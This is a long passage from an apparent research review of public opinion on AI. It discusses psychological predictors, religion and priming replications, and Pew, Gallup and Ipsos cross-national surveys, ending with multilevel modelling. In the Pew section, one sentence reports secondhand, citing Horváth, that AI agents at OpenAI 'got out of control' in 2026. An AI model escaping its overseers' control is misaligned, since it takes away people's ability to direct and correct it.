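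Relatedness had the strongest relationship with enthusiasm. On a seven-point scale, people one standard deviation higher in relatedness were 0.5 to 0.8 points more positive about AI, depending on the country, and about half a point less negative. People who felt competent were also more positive and less negative in every country. People who felt autonomous were less negative in all six countries but more positive only in Finland. The three needs, together with demographics, use of smart devices and happiness, explained 17% to 28% of the variance, more than the personality traits did in the American or Polish study.

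But the questions were all about new technologies rather than needs in general. One autonomy statement was "The new technologies intrude in my life". People who agree with that are already complaining about technology, so it would not be surprising if they disliked AI too.

The survey also asked people how happy they were overall, a question unrelated to technology. A difference of one standard deviation in happiness was always associated with a difference of less than 0.1 points in attitudes to AI. If people viewed AI more favorably because their lives were going well, the association should have been stronger.

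The Finnish follow-up is better evidence because it surveyed the same 828 people in 2021 and 2022. People whose sense of relatedness had risen by a standard deviation became 0.22 points more positive about AI, and those whose autonomy had risen became 0.14 points more positive. Both groups also became slightly less negative. Changes in competence made no clear difference.

Comparing people with their earlier selves rules out stable temperament as the explanation, but it doesn't show that satisfying people's needs changes their view of AI, which is what Bergdahl and colleagues suggest. Someone who came to like a new smartwatch that year, for example, might have felt better about both technology and AI.

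### Predicting an attitude from itself

Some studies seem to explain far more than 14%, usually because they predict one attitude to AI from another. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, age, gender, marital status, employment and use of AI explained 8% of the variance in general anxiety about AI. Adding five psychological scales raised this to 51%. One of the strongest new predictors, "technoparanoia", was itself close to a measure of anxiety about AI, since it included statements such as "AI is being secretly used to monitor society."

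Other studies have the same problem:

- *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* explains half of the variance in nursing students' anxiety about AI, but its main predictor is their attitude to AI (β = 0.67).
- In the larger Serbian sample, negative attitudes to AI predicted seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity at about 0.5 in both men and women.
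- Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked Japanese participants whether AI should decide legal disputes, and the best predictor of acceptance was what they already expected of AI.

Results like these can show how people's opinions about AI are related to one another, but not where those opinions come from. To find that out, researchers need predictors they can measure without mentioning AI or technology, such as conspiracy mentality and the Big Five personality traits.

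Testing many relationships at once can also produce false positives. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared people who watched their diet with people who didn't on nine scales. Healthy eaters were significantly more concerned that society overlooks the consequences of AI (p = 0.027). But nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05 even if no real differences exist (1 − 0.95⁹). The researchers applied a correction that requires the strongest of nine results to have a p-value below about 0.006, and the diet difference was no longer significant. Two gender differences also lost significance, women's greater fear of a machine revolt and men's greater fear of losing their jobs to AI. Many smaller studies apply no such correction.

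The samples are also narrow. *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022), a Turkish study, had 350 participants with an average age of 24, and 74% of them were women. Stein and colleagues' participants all did online piecework, and two-thirds of them were men. Both samples therefore provide little evidence about retired people who rarely go online.

The most serious gap is that nearly all these questionnaires measure how much people like AI, not how much they fear a catastrophe. The same trait could go with both. Agreeable people like AI more, for example, but Jovančević and colleagues cite research in which both agreeable and neurotic people were more in favour of regulating it strictly. The American study therefore doesn't show that people who worry about human extinction are disagreeable or prone to conspiracy theories.

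### Trust or temperament?

Schepman and Rodway compared personality and trust most directly, by adding measures of trust to a regression that already included demographics and the Big Five. People who distrusted corporations viewed AI more negatively overall. People who trusted others in general saw more benefits in AI but were not clearly less worried about its dangers. Perhaps people blame companies in particular for what might go wrong.

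Two predictors in the American results also involve trust. Agreeableness, which includes trust in others, was the only Big Five trait that mattered. Conspiracy mentality, which is largely distrust of institutions, was measured with five questions, compared with 44 for the Big Five. It still added half as much explained variance as they did, even though it was entered into the model last.

The strongest argument for distrust as an explanation for concern is how quickly opinion has changed. Temperament changes slowly, so it can hardly explain why young Americans became so much more concerned within four years, or why Democrats overtook Republicans on several measures. Trust in companies can change that fast, and since 2024 confidence in AI companies has fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans, in line with the changes in their concern.

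Distrust of the companies and institutions behind AI therefore probably accounts for more of the variation in concern than temperament does, although too few studies have measured both to say how much more. The link between distrust and concern may also differ between political groups. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites earlier research in which the relationship between trust and support for AI depended on ideology.

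Trust in AI itself is weaker evidence because it is so close to a favourable attitude towards AI. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that people who thought AI useful were more willing to use it because they trusted and liked it more. This helps explain who will use AI, but people who trust it with everyday tasks can still distrust its developers' influence on the future.

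## Religion: survey evidence and priming experiments

People who are more religious seem more anxious about AI but also more willing to ask it for advice. Both findings rest on a few studies, most of them American. A well-known set of experiments suggested that thinking about God makes people more open to AI, but other researchers failed to reproduce most of the results.

Researchers measure religion in at least three ways. Affiliation is the religion a person identifies with, strength of belief is how religious they consider themselves, and practice is how often they pray or attend services. Affiliation doesn't distinguish a Catholic who attends Mass only at Christmas from a nun, so a poll that compares Catholics with Protestants provides little evidence about the effects of devotion.

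### Affiliation, belief and practice

The most direct evidence on concern comes from *God or the Machine?* (2026). In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. A second survey, of 411 religious Americans, linked stronger religiosity to seeing AI as a threat, but it had no non-believers for comparison. The researchers suspected that an aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God created humans in his image partly explained the findings. The American Clearer Thinking study also found that spiritual people were more concerned, though many people call themselves spiritual without belonging to a religion.

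Exposure to AI could also affect how religious people are. In a 2023 experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI lowered religious conviction. If exposure to AI weakens faith, the most religious people will tend to be those with the least exposure to it.

Acceptance shows a different pattern. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*) asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. People who considered themselves more religious did so more often, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.27. The correlations rose to 0.31 and 0.33 when religiosity was measured by the average of how often people prayed and how often they attended services. In both samples, each extra point on that seven-point measure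 was associated with a score 0.30 points higher on the seven-point scale for seeking advice from chatbots, after controlling for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Practice may appear to matter more than belief partly because the questions had different answer scales. The questions about prayer, services and chatbots all ran from "never" to "once a day or more", while the belief question ran from "not at all" religious upwards. Some people favour the high end of any frequency scale, so they would look both more observant and keener on chatbots. The practice score also averaged two questions, which makes it less noisy than a single rating. Because it combines prayer with attendance, it can't show whether going to services matters more than praying alone.

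Most of the association between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious people also sought moral advice more often from 13 other sources that had nothing to do with AI or religion. Controlling for this habit reduced the association by 81% in the first sample and 66% in the second. Religious people were also more inclined to see chatbots as moral authorities, which accounted for a smaller part of the association.

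These results are compatible with the ones on anxiety, because someone who asks everyone for advice may also ask a chatbot, even if they worry about AI. But none of these samples measured both attitudes, so it is only a guess that the same people hold them.

There is even less evidence on religious affiliation. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative. Non-Christians had slightly stronger feelings, both positive and negative, and non-believers had the strongest and most varied emotions. But "non-Christian" can include Muslims, Jews and Hindus, whose views on AI may have little in common. Zheng and colleagues' samples are also unsuitable for comparing these groups, since the first had 203 Christians but only four Muslims, four Jews and two Hindus.

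### AI systems with subjective experience

The evidence on religion and demand for regulation concerns AI systems that could perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about such systems in May 2024. The median estimate of the probability that they already existed was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. But when asked separately when AI would be more likely than not to have subjective experience, 18% of the public and 17% of researchers answered that it already was.

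Respondents rated statements about what governments should do from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A regression tested whether religiosity, measured on a seven-point scale, predicted their answers after controlling for age, gender, politics and use of AI.

| Governments should | Public, average | Researchers, average | More religious people agreed more among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate such systems now | 0.81 | −0.10 | The public |
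| Ban them | −0.13 | −0.91 | The public |
| Encourage their development and use | −0.47 | −0.22 | Researchers |

Researchers on average leaned against government encouragement, so the religious ones may only have been less opposed to it.

These associations could be quite weak. Each person saw a random seven of the fourteen statements about governance, risks and benefits, so each statement received about 360 answers from the public and 250 from researchers. In samples of that size, a standardised coefficient must reach about 0.10 for the public and 0.12 for researchers to be statistically significant. A coefficient just above these thresholds would explain little more than 1% of the variation in answers.

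Some of the results may also be due to chance. The researchers tested religiosity against fourteen statements in each of two groups, making 28 tests, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They call the analysis exploratory. The two results for the public are at least consistent with each other.

If the split between the public and researchers is real, nationality might explain it. The researchers had published at international conferences, and the regression did not control for country. Religious researchers may come more often from countries where people are keen on AI, in which case their religiosity would partly reflect where they live. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, so the respondents may not be typical of the field.

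Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of regulating AI now, but among people with the same politics, the more religious were more supportive. Because religious Americans lean to the right, comparing believers with non-believers without accounting for politics could miss the association between religiosity and support altogether.

Dreksler and colleagues could not tell whether people wanted rules to protect humans or the AI. Religious members of the public did not expect such systems significantly sooner or later than others did, so a difference in urgency probably isn't the reason. Believers may object to creating a being with feelings because they think only God should do so. That objection would not apply to a system that denies people loans, and someone who wants to ban artificial minds might be content to use a chatbot.

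### Reminders of God

A survey can't show whether religion itself changes how people view AI, because religious people differ from others in many other ways. Priming experiments try to avoid this problem by reminding a random half of the participants of an idea and then comparing the two halves.

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight priming experiments with 2,462 participants in total. Participants reminded of God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider an AI's. The choices ranged from films and food to mutual funds and dental procedures. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them, and in another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music (Fuqua School of Business, *Research Suggests Thinking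 About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*).

People still preferred human advice overall. Keisha Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke University, said that thoughts of God brought the choice closer to 50/50 in many situations.

The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and therefore more aware that humans, themselves included, are limited and make mistakes, which makes human advice seem less essential. One experiment tested a rival explanation, that God and AI both seem mysterious, and did not support it. Karataş and Cutright also analysed data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of automated investment services (robo-advisors) and found a pattern consistent with the experiments. As with other surveys, religiosity was not randomly assigned, so these data cannot establish that religion caused the pattern.

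Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five original online experiments. None of the replications produced an effect distinguishable from zero. In FORRT's replication database, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* lists the first four effects as correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. If half of all participants chose the AI's recommendation, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that about 51.5% of those reminded of God chose it, compared with 48.5% of the rest.

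In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. The second point is plausible, because opinions of AI have changed a lot since ChatGPT came out. The first is harder to use as a defence. People who write sincerely about God when asked are probably more religious than those who don't, so comparing only the sincere writers with the control group would undo the random assignment. Moore and colleagues couldn't explain why the effects had disappeared, but pointed out that because they had followed the original methods so closely, any condition the effect depends on must be hard to spot.

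Other research on reminders of God has had similar problems. Karataş and Cutright cited earlier findings that such reminders make people take more risks, according to extracts in Living on the Real World's *Remedial reading*. A 2015 paper had reported this effect in all nine of its studies. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications of experiments from that paper, with 1,104 participants, neither of which found the effect.

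Thinking about God therefore probably has close to no effect on online choices. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the dental clinic experiment, which might have worked for reasons that don't apply to a writing task. Cutright's separate observation that religious people are generally more open to AI recommendations doesn't depend on priming, and it fits what Zheng and colleagues found about moral advice. These experiments measured acceptance of AI rather than concern about it.

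### Shinto, Buddhism and ease with AI

Writers on technology often say that people in East Asia are comfortable with robots and AI because of their religious traditions. Shinto holds that spirits can inhabit natural and man-made things, a belief called animism, and some Buddhist schools draw no sharp line between living beings and objects. They say Christianity gives humans a unique place in creation, so a machine that talks and reasons seems to threaten that status.

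Comparing countries can't establish that animistic beliefs reduce concern about AI. Japan differs from the United States in religion, but also in its economy, its politics and the age of its population. The explanation also fits South Korea poorly, because concern about AI is low there even though the country has no Shinto tradition of its own and has many Christians. A proper test would be to ask individuals about animistic beliefs, without mentioning technology, and see whether those who hold them worry less about AI than other people in the same country.

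A study would then have to check how much of the gap in worry between countries these beliefs could explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japanese people score one standard deviation higher on animism than Americans, and that within each country, scoring one standard deviation higher on animism is associated with 0.1 standard deviations less worry. Animism would then account for a gap in worry of only 0.1 standard deviations. If the actual gap were 0.5, other factors would have to explain four-fifths of it.

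*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* measured animistic tendencies directly in Japan. Its two studies, with 168 and 120 participants, asked people to write about either God or their daily activities, then evaluate AI-generated art and make investment decisions. Animistic tendencies predicted how small people felt in the first study and how accepting they were of human imperfection in the second, but the researchers reported no link between animism and attitudes to AI.

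In the Japanese studies, writing about God made participants feel smaller, as Karataş and Cutright would predict. But it did not change their view of human imperfection, which is the second step of the mechanism, or their preferences about AI. Samples this small could easily have missed a modest effect, since a study of 120 people is likely to detect a correlation only if it is about 0.25 or larger.

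Zheng and colleagues tested a related idea in the United States with mostly Christian participants. If seeing a mind in a machine puts people at ease with it, those who think of chatbots as humanlike should consult them more. They did, but thinking of chatbots as humanlike no longer predicted how often people consulted them once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as the general habit of seeking advice. People who prayed and attended services more often were also more likely to think of chatbots as humanlike, so the tendency to see minds in machines is evidently not confined to Shinto or Buddhist cultures.

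Followers of Asian religious traditions do not always welcome machines. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which exposure to robot preachers in a Buddhist temple and a Taoist temple weakened people's religious commitment. Worshippers found the robots less credible than human preachers. Preaching is a narrow use of AI, and people who want a human preacher may accept robots for other work in the temple. Still, there is little direct evidence that animism explains East Asian attitudes to AI.

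### Religious leaders as a source of cues

If party leaders can move opinion on AI, religious leaders might too. The Catholic Church has been particularly outspoken. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* describes it as a warning about technological change that could trample on human rights. In July the Holy See stressed that countries need to cooperate on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

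The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh suggests in *Thought for the week* that the letter may strengthen calls for rules on privacy, labour and transparency. It could persuade officials even if few Catholics read the 42,300-word text.

None of this shows what believers think. The Vatican had already cautioned in 2025 against putting artefacts in God's place, and Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle. Yet religious Americans in Zheng and colleagues' samples were more likely than others to ask chatbots for moral advice. Those samples date from before the encyclical and were mostly Christian, not specifically Catholic, so they can't show whether Catholics have since followed the pope's warning.

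Religious believers sometimes set their own limits on AI. In 2024, the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest", but a public backlash led it to withdraw the AI's clerical title within two days.

To find out whether the encyclical changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to have interviewed the same Catholics before and after May 2026, along with Protestants for comparison. If concern rose equally in both groups, the cause was probably something else in the news. If it rose mainly among Catholics who attend Mass, who are the most likely to have heard about the letter in church, the pope would be a more plausible cause. The effect of a papal cue would also be easier to separate from partisanship than that of a party cue, because American Catholics vote for both parties.

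## Cross-national surveys: which countries are most worried

Americans, Australians, Canadians and Brazilians are among the people most worried about AI. People in much of Asia and Africa report less worry, although in some of those countries few have heard much about AI. The ranking depends on the question asked, and the results of two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 seem to conflict on whether most of the world is worried.

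### Concern in 37 countries

Pew published a survey of 37 countries on 17 September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness of AI was growing, and so was concern in some places.

Sources differ on the sample's size and interview dates. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports more than 42,000 people, interviewed between early February and mid-May. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports more than 50,000, with interviews continuing until June. The smaller figure may exclude the United States, where Pew Research Center asked its question about concern on 22–28 June. All the interviews took place before September, when, according to Horváth, worry about AI became more prominent in public debate after AI agents at OpenAI got out of control.

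Pew asked people in 37 countries the same question about concern and excitement that it uses in its American surveys. The median share across countries was 37% for people more concerned than excited and 41% for those who felt both equally, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The most concerned countries were Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%), according to the Russian news site АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

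TechSpot names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Perhaps excitement led in those four by margins small enough to be due to chance, and TechSpot counted them as ties. Even by АПН's count, excitement did not lead in 32 countries.

Low concern about AI doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm. In Bangladesh, only 10% of people were mainly excited. If even fewer were mainly concerned, over 80% must have felt both equally or given no answer.

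People were more pessimistic about jobs. A median of 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years, while 9% expected more jobs, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. TechSpot reports that "fewer jobs" was the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were Nigeria, where 27% expected more jobs and 26% fewer, and Thailand and the Philippines, where "not sure" was more common than either. In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it.

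Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers concern and excitement about AI in 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. The median shares across the countries were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited.

Median concern rose from 34% to 37%, but the second survey covered a dozen more countries, which could have raised the median even if nobody became more worried. Comparing the same country in both years is safer. American concern rose from 50% to 52%, which could be chance. Horváth reports that concern also rose in Hungary.

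### South Korea, Brazil and the divide between rich and poor

Concern is generally more widespread in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, but there are large exceptions. The table shows Pew's results for four high-income countries, all from 2026 except South Korea's figure for concern.

| Country | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor |
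|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 53% | 76% | 52% |
| United States | 52% | 71% | 46% |
| Canada | 50% | 61% | 41% |
| South Korea | 16% (2025) | 76% | 54% |

South Korea had the lowest concern of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025. A year later, South Koreans tied with Australians as the most likely to expect job losses and were the most likely to expect greater inequality. It seems unlikely that opinion changed that much in a year, since excitement still exceeded concern there in 2026, according to АПН.

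The 2025 figures suggest that South Koreans were more ambivalent than content. In no country were more than 30% of people mainly excited about AI, so at least 54% of South Koreans must have been equally excited and concerned or given no answer. Any explanation of why East Asians are supposedly at ease with AI, such as animism, also has to explain why South Koreans expect it to do so much harm.

Brazil is an exception in the other direction, a middle-income country whose people are as concerned as Americans. About half of Brazilians were also mainly concerned in 2025, so the 2026 result was not a fluke. Israel is rich, but 29% of its people were mainly excited, more than in any other country on АПН's list.

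India fits the simple pattern better. In 2025, 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and only 14% in the same survey had heard a lot about it.

### How Pew and Gallup can both be right

Gallup published the first results from its survey with Microsoft on 22 September, five days after Pew. They cover a different set of 37 countries, and the survey will eventually cover 140. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concludes that optimism outweighs concern, although worry is high in Western countries.

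In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pew, by contrast, found more concern than excitement in almost every country it surveyed.

Pew's middle answer accounts for part of the difference. In a country matching Pew's 2025 medians, 34% would be mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally concerned and excited. If the people in the middle had to choose, and 30 of those 42 points went to the positive side, the two sides would tie at 46%. The country would therefore look positive if more than about 71% of the middle group leaned that way, which is a large share but possible.

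In the United States, by contrast, the same arithmetic rules out a hidden positive majority. Even if everyone who gave the middle answer in the June 2026 survey that Roser cites had chosen the positive side, that side would have reached only 46% (9% plus 37%). Gallup didn't find a positive majority among Americans.

Canada's results show that the middle answer can't be the whole explanation. Half of Canadians told Pew they were mainly concerned, so counting everyone else as positive would produce only a tie. Canada also ranked near the top for worry in Gallup's survey, but was not one of the three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones.

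Pew and Gallup were probably measuring different attitudes. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement about the *increased* use of AI, while Gallup measured their emotional response to AI itself. A nurse who relies on AI but fears that scammers will use it could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a negative one.

Some of Gallup's most optimistic figures also leave out people who haven't heard of AI. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. The median share who knew that AI tools existed was 81%. If 55% of aware adults were hopeful in a country with that level of awareness, they would make up about 45% of all adults.

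In 18 countries, a majority of adults aware of AI expected it to be good for the country as a whole, compared with 25 countries where a majority expected it to be good for daily life. Americans in the Clearer Thinking study similarly worried more for society than for themselves.

The count of "34 of 37" countries also treats a one-point lead the same as a forty-point lead and gives Malta as much weight as the United States. Pew's medians ignore population too, so neither survey shows what share of the world's people are worried.

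The surveys agree more on where worry is highest. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top, and that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He had not yet seen results from Germany or France.

Pessimism about AI extends beyond the West. South Koreans are at least as pessimistic as any Western public about its effects on jobs and inequality, and Egypt and Palestine were among Gallup's three most negative countries on balance. Diego-Rosell suggests that living with a lot of stress may make people more negative about AI, though Gallup's data can't show by how much.

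A country's ranking can also differ between the two surveys. Gallup puts Britain near the top for worry, but in Pew's 2025 survey about 40% of Britons were mainly concerned (47% of women and 32% of men), only a little above the median of 34%.

### Other international surveys

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

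This measures salience more than concern, so a result of one third is compatible with much higher shares in surveys that ask only about AI.

GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Public First's respondents often mentioned job losses, misuse and loss of human control, and that many described AI that "takes control". Fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies. More than 90% of respondents believed that AI would transform the world (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*), though they evidently disagreed about whether to fear it.

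The polling company Ipsos runs an annual survey called the AI Monitor. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that in the fifth edition, excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and the same people often felt both. This fits the large middle group that Pew found.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Pew found a similar divide, but trust in AI is not the opposite of concern about it. Some people who told Gallup they felt positive about AI also said they didn't trust its results.

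### Age, gender and education across countries

Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) found that older people were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned in 18 of 25 countries. The gap was small in the United States but large in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

In many countries older people were also less likely to answer. Pew's percentages include people who gave no answer, so this lowers the share of older people counted as concerned, and the true age gap in concern may be wider than reported. It also lowers the share counted as excited, which makes the age gap in excitement look larger. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over, and part of that gap could come from older people not answering.

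The age gap has since begun to close in some countries, as it has in the United States. АПН reports that older people were still more likely to be concerned in 2026, but that the recent growth in concern came from young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

The usual age gap reverses on jobs. The News International reports that people aged 18 to 34 were more likely than older people to expect job losses in countries as different as Canada, France, Sweden, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Malaysia. Stan (2026) reports in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* that the European Commission found a similar fear among younger workers. Self-interest theory would predict this pattern in rich and poor countries alike, because a 25-year-old has forty years of work ahead.

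Pew found women more concerned than men in only some countries. The 15-point gap in Britain is one of the clearer cases. In more than half of the countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI, so part of the gender gap may come from differences in familiarity, which Pew's comparisons don't control for.

Whether more educated people are more or less worried depends on the question. In about half of the countries in 2025, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned. In many middle-income countries in 2026, richer and more educated people were more likely to expect job losses. Much of this gap exists because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure, according to TechSpot.

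Awareness of AI has a similarly mixed relationship with opinion. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In 2026, people who had heard more about AI were also more likely to expect it to destroy jobs. Both findings can hold because people who know little about AI are less likely to have a firm opinion, whether hopeful or gloomy.

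### Can the figures be compared?

Some of the differences between countries come from how pollsters reach people. In poorer countries, online panels recruit mostly educated city dwellers, who are the most likely to have used AI. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

Pew's Greek figures indicate how large the resulting error could be. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. A poll of only the first group would put Greece, one of the most worried countries in 2025, close to South Korea at the bottom of the ranking. Surveys that use online panels may therefore exaggerate optimism in poorer countries.

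Pew avoids this problem by using nationally representative samples, but its survey method varies by country. In 2025 it surveyed people by telephone in 13 countries and in person in ten, while most Americans and Australians answered online. People often give more negative answers online than to an interviewer, which may partly explain why the United States and Australia ranked near the top for concern. The difference in method can't explain the whole pattern, because Pew found about as much concern by telephone in Italy and in person in Brazil.

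Translation is harder to check. "Excited" can mean eager or stirred up, and many languages have no single word that covers both. In his article on the Pew survey, Horváth describes people as enthusiastic or curious about AI but also worried. A Hungarian who is curious about AI without being enthusiastic might count as excited under one translation but not another.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, is a bigger problem for Ipsos than for Pew. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products excite them and, separately, that these products make them nervous, so some people who agree with both may not have mixed feelings. Pew asks people to choose whether they are more excited, more concerned, or equally both, so its large middle group is better evidence that mixed feelings are common.

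Low awareness makes national rankings harder to interpret. In Kenya, 12% of adults had heard a lot about AI in 2025, and the median share across countries who had heard nothing was 14%. When people can't say what AI will do, the percentage who are worried is lower, but the percentage who are hopeful is no higher.

In a 2026 Pew survey, half of Hungarians said AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 71% of Americans. But only 6% of Hungarians expected more jobs, while 17% expected little change and over a quarter were unsure. Among Hungarians who gave an opinion, 68% expected fewer jobs. Much of the gap between the two countries may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than optimism, though a fair comparison would also exclude Americans who were unsure.

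Finally, people under authoritarian governments may hide their worries, particularly if the government promotes AI as a national achievement. This possibility matters most for China, where earlier surveys found people unusually optimistic about AI. Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor Public First's poll included China, so neither can confirm or correct that finding.

Researchers can test for such caution with a list experiment. They show half the participants three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 30% must agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed their view.

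In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments to estimate support for the Chinese Communist Party. More than 90% of participants expressed support when asked directly, but the estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. Worry about AI is surely less dangerous to admit than opposition to the party, so survey answers about AI are probably less distorted. A list experiment with a statement such as "AI will do more harm than good" could measure the distortion.

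## Statistical explanations of differences between countries

Countries where many people worry about AI tend to be rich, democratic, well educated and individualistic. Any of these traits might make people worry, but it is hard to tell which ones do because they usually occur together. The evidence is strongest for democracy, but even there the cause could be something correlated with democracy that the researchers didn't measure.

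### People within countries

A multilevel model is a regression for people who belong to groups, such as pupils in schools or citizens in countries. It estimates two equations at once:

- A person's worry = their country's baseline + the contribution of their own traits + whatever is left over for that person
- A country's baseline = the average baseline + the contribution of national characteristics + whatever is left over for that country

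Suppose that worry averages 6 out of 10 in one country and 4 in another. In both countries, each extra point of distrust in companies goes with 0.5 points more worry, and people in the first country are 2 points more distrustful on average. Distrust then accounts for 1 point of the 2-point gap (0.5 × 2). The other point is a difference between the countries' baselines, which the second equation relates to national characteristics such as income.

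A multilevel model accounts for the grouping of people within countries. An ordinary regression would treat 1,000 people in each of 30 countries as 30,000 separate pieces of evidence about how national income relates to concern about AI risk, although there are only 30 national incomes. That would make many chance patterns look significant. A multilevel model can also allow a trait to predict concern more strongly in some countries than in others.

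Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, which ended in March 2020. Among people who gave a clear answer, the share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India. But differences between economies accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variance in answers, because large numbers of people took each side in nearly every economy.

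### Why 30 countries are too few

A survey might cover 30 countries: 14 rich democracies, 13 poor autocracies, two poor democracies and one rich autocracy. If people in the rich democracies worry more than people in the poor autocracies, either wealth or democracy could be the reason. Only the other three countries can help separate the two, so an AI scandal in one of them during the week of the survey could change the conclusion.

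Real countries are less neatly sorted, but the problem is similar. Suppose that income, democracy, education and individualism all correlate with one another at 0.8 across 30 countries, and that together they explain half of the differences in worry. The standard error of each standardised coefficient is

√[(1 − *R*²) / (*n* − *k* − 1)] × √[1 / (1 − *R*ₓ²)]

where *R*² is the share of the differences in worry that the predictors explain (0.5), *n* is the number of countries (30), *k* is the number of predictors (4), and *R*ₓ² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other three account for (0.74 here). The result is 0.14 × 1.95 = 0.28, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.57. If the predictors were unrelated, the margin would be only ±0.29.

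A study like this would usually fail to detect even a true coefficient of 0.4, which would be large. Reducing the margin of error to ±0.2 would require about 190 countries, nearly all the countries in the world. Interviewing more people in each country would barely help. Leaving out a predictor such as education wouldn't help either, because the coefficients on the remaining predictors would then include education's contribution.

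### Democracy

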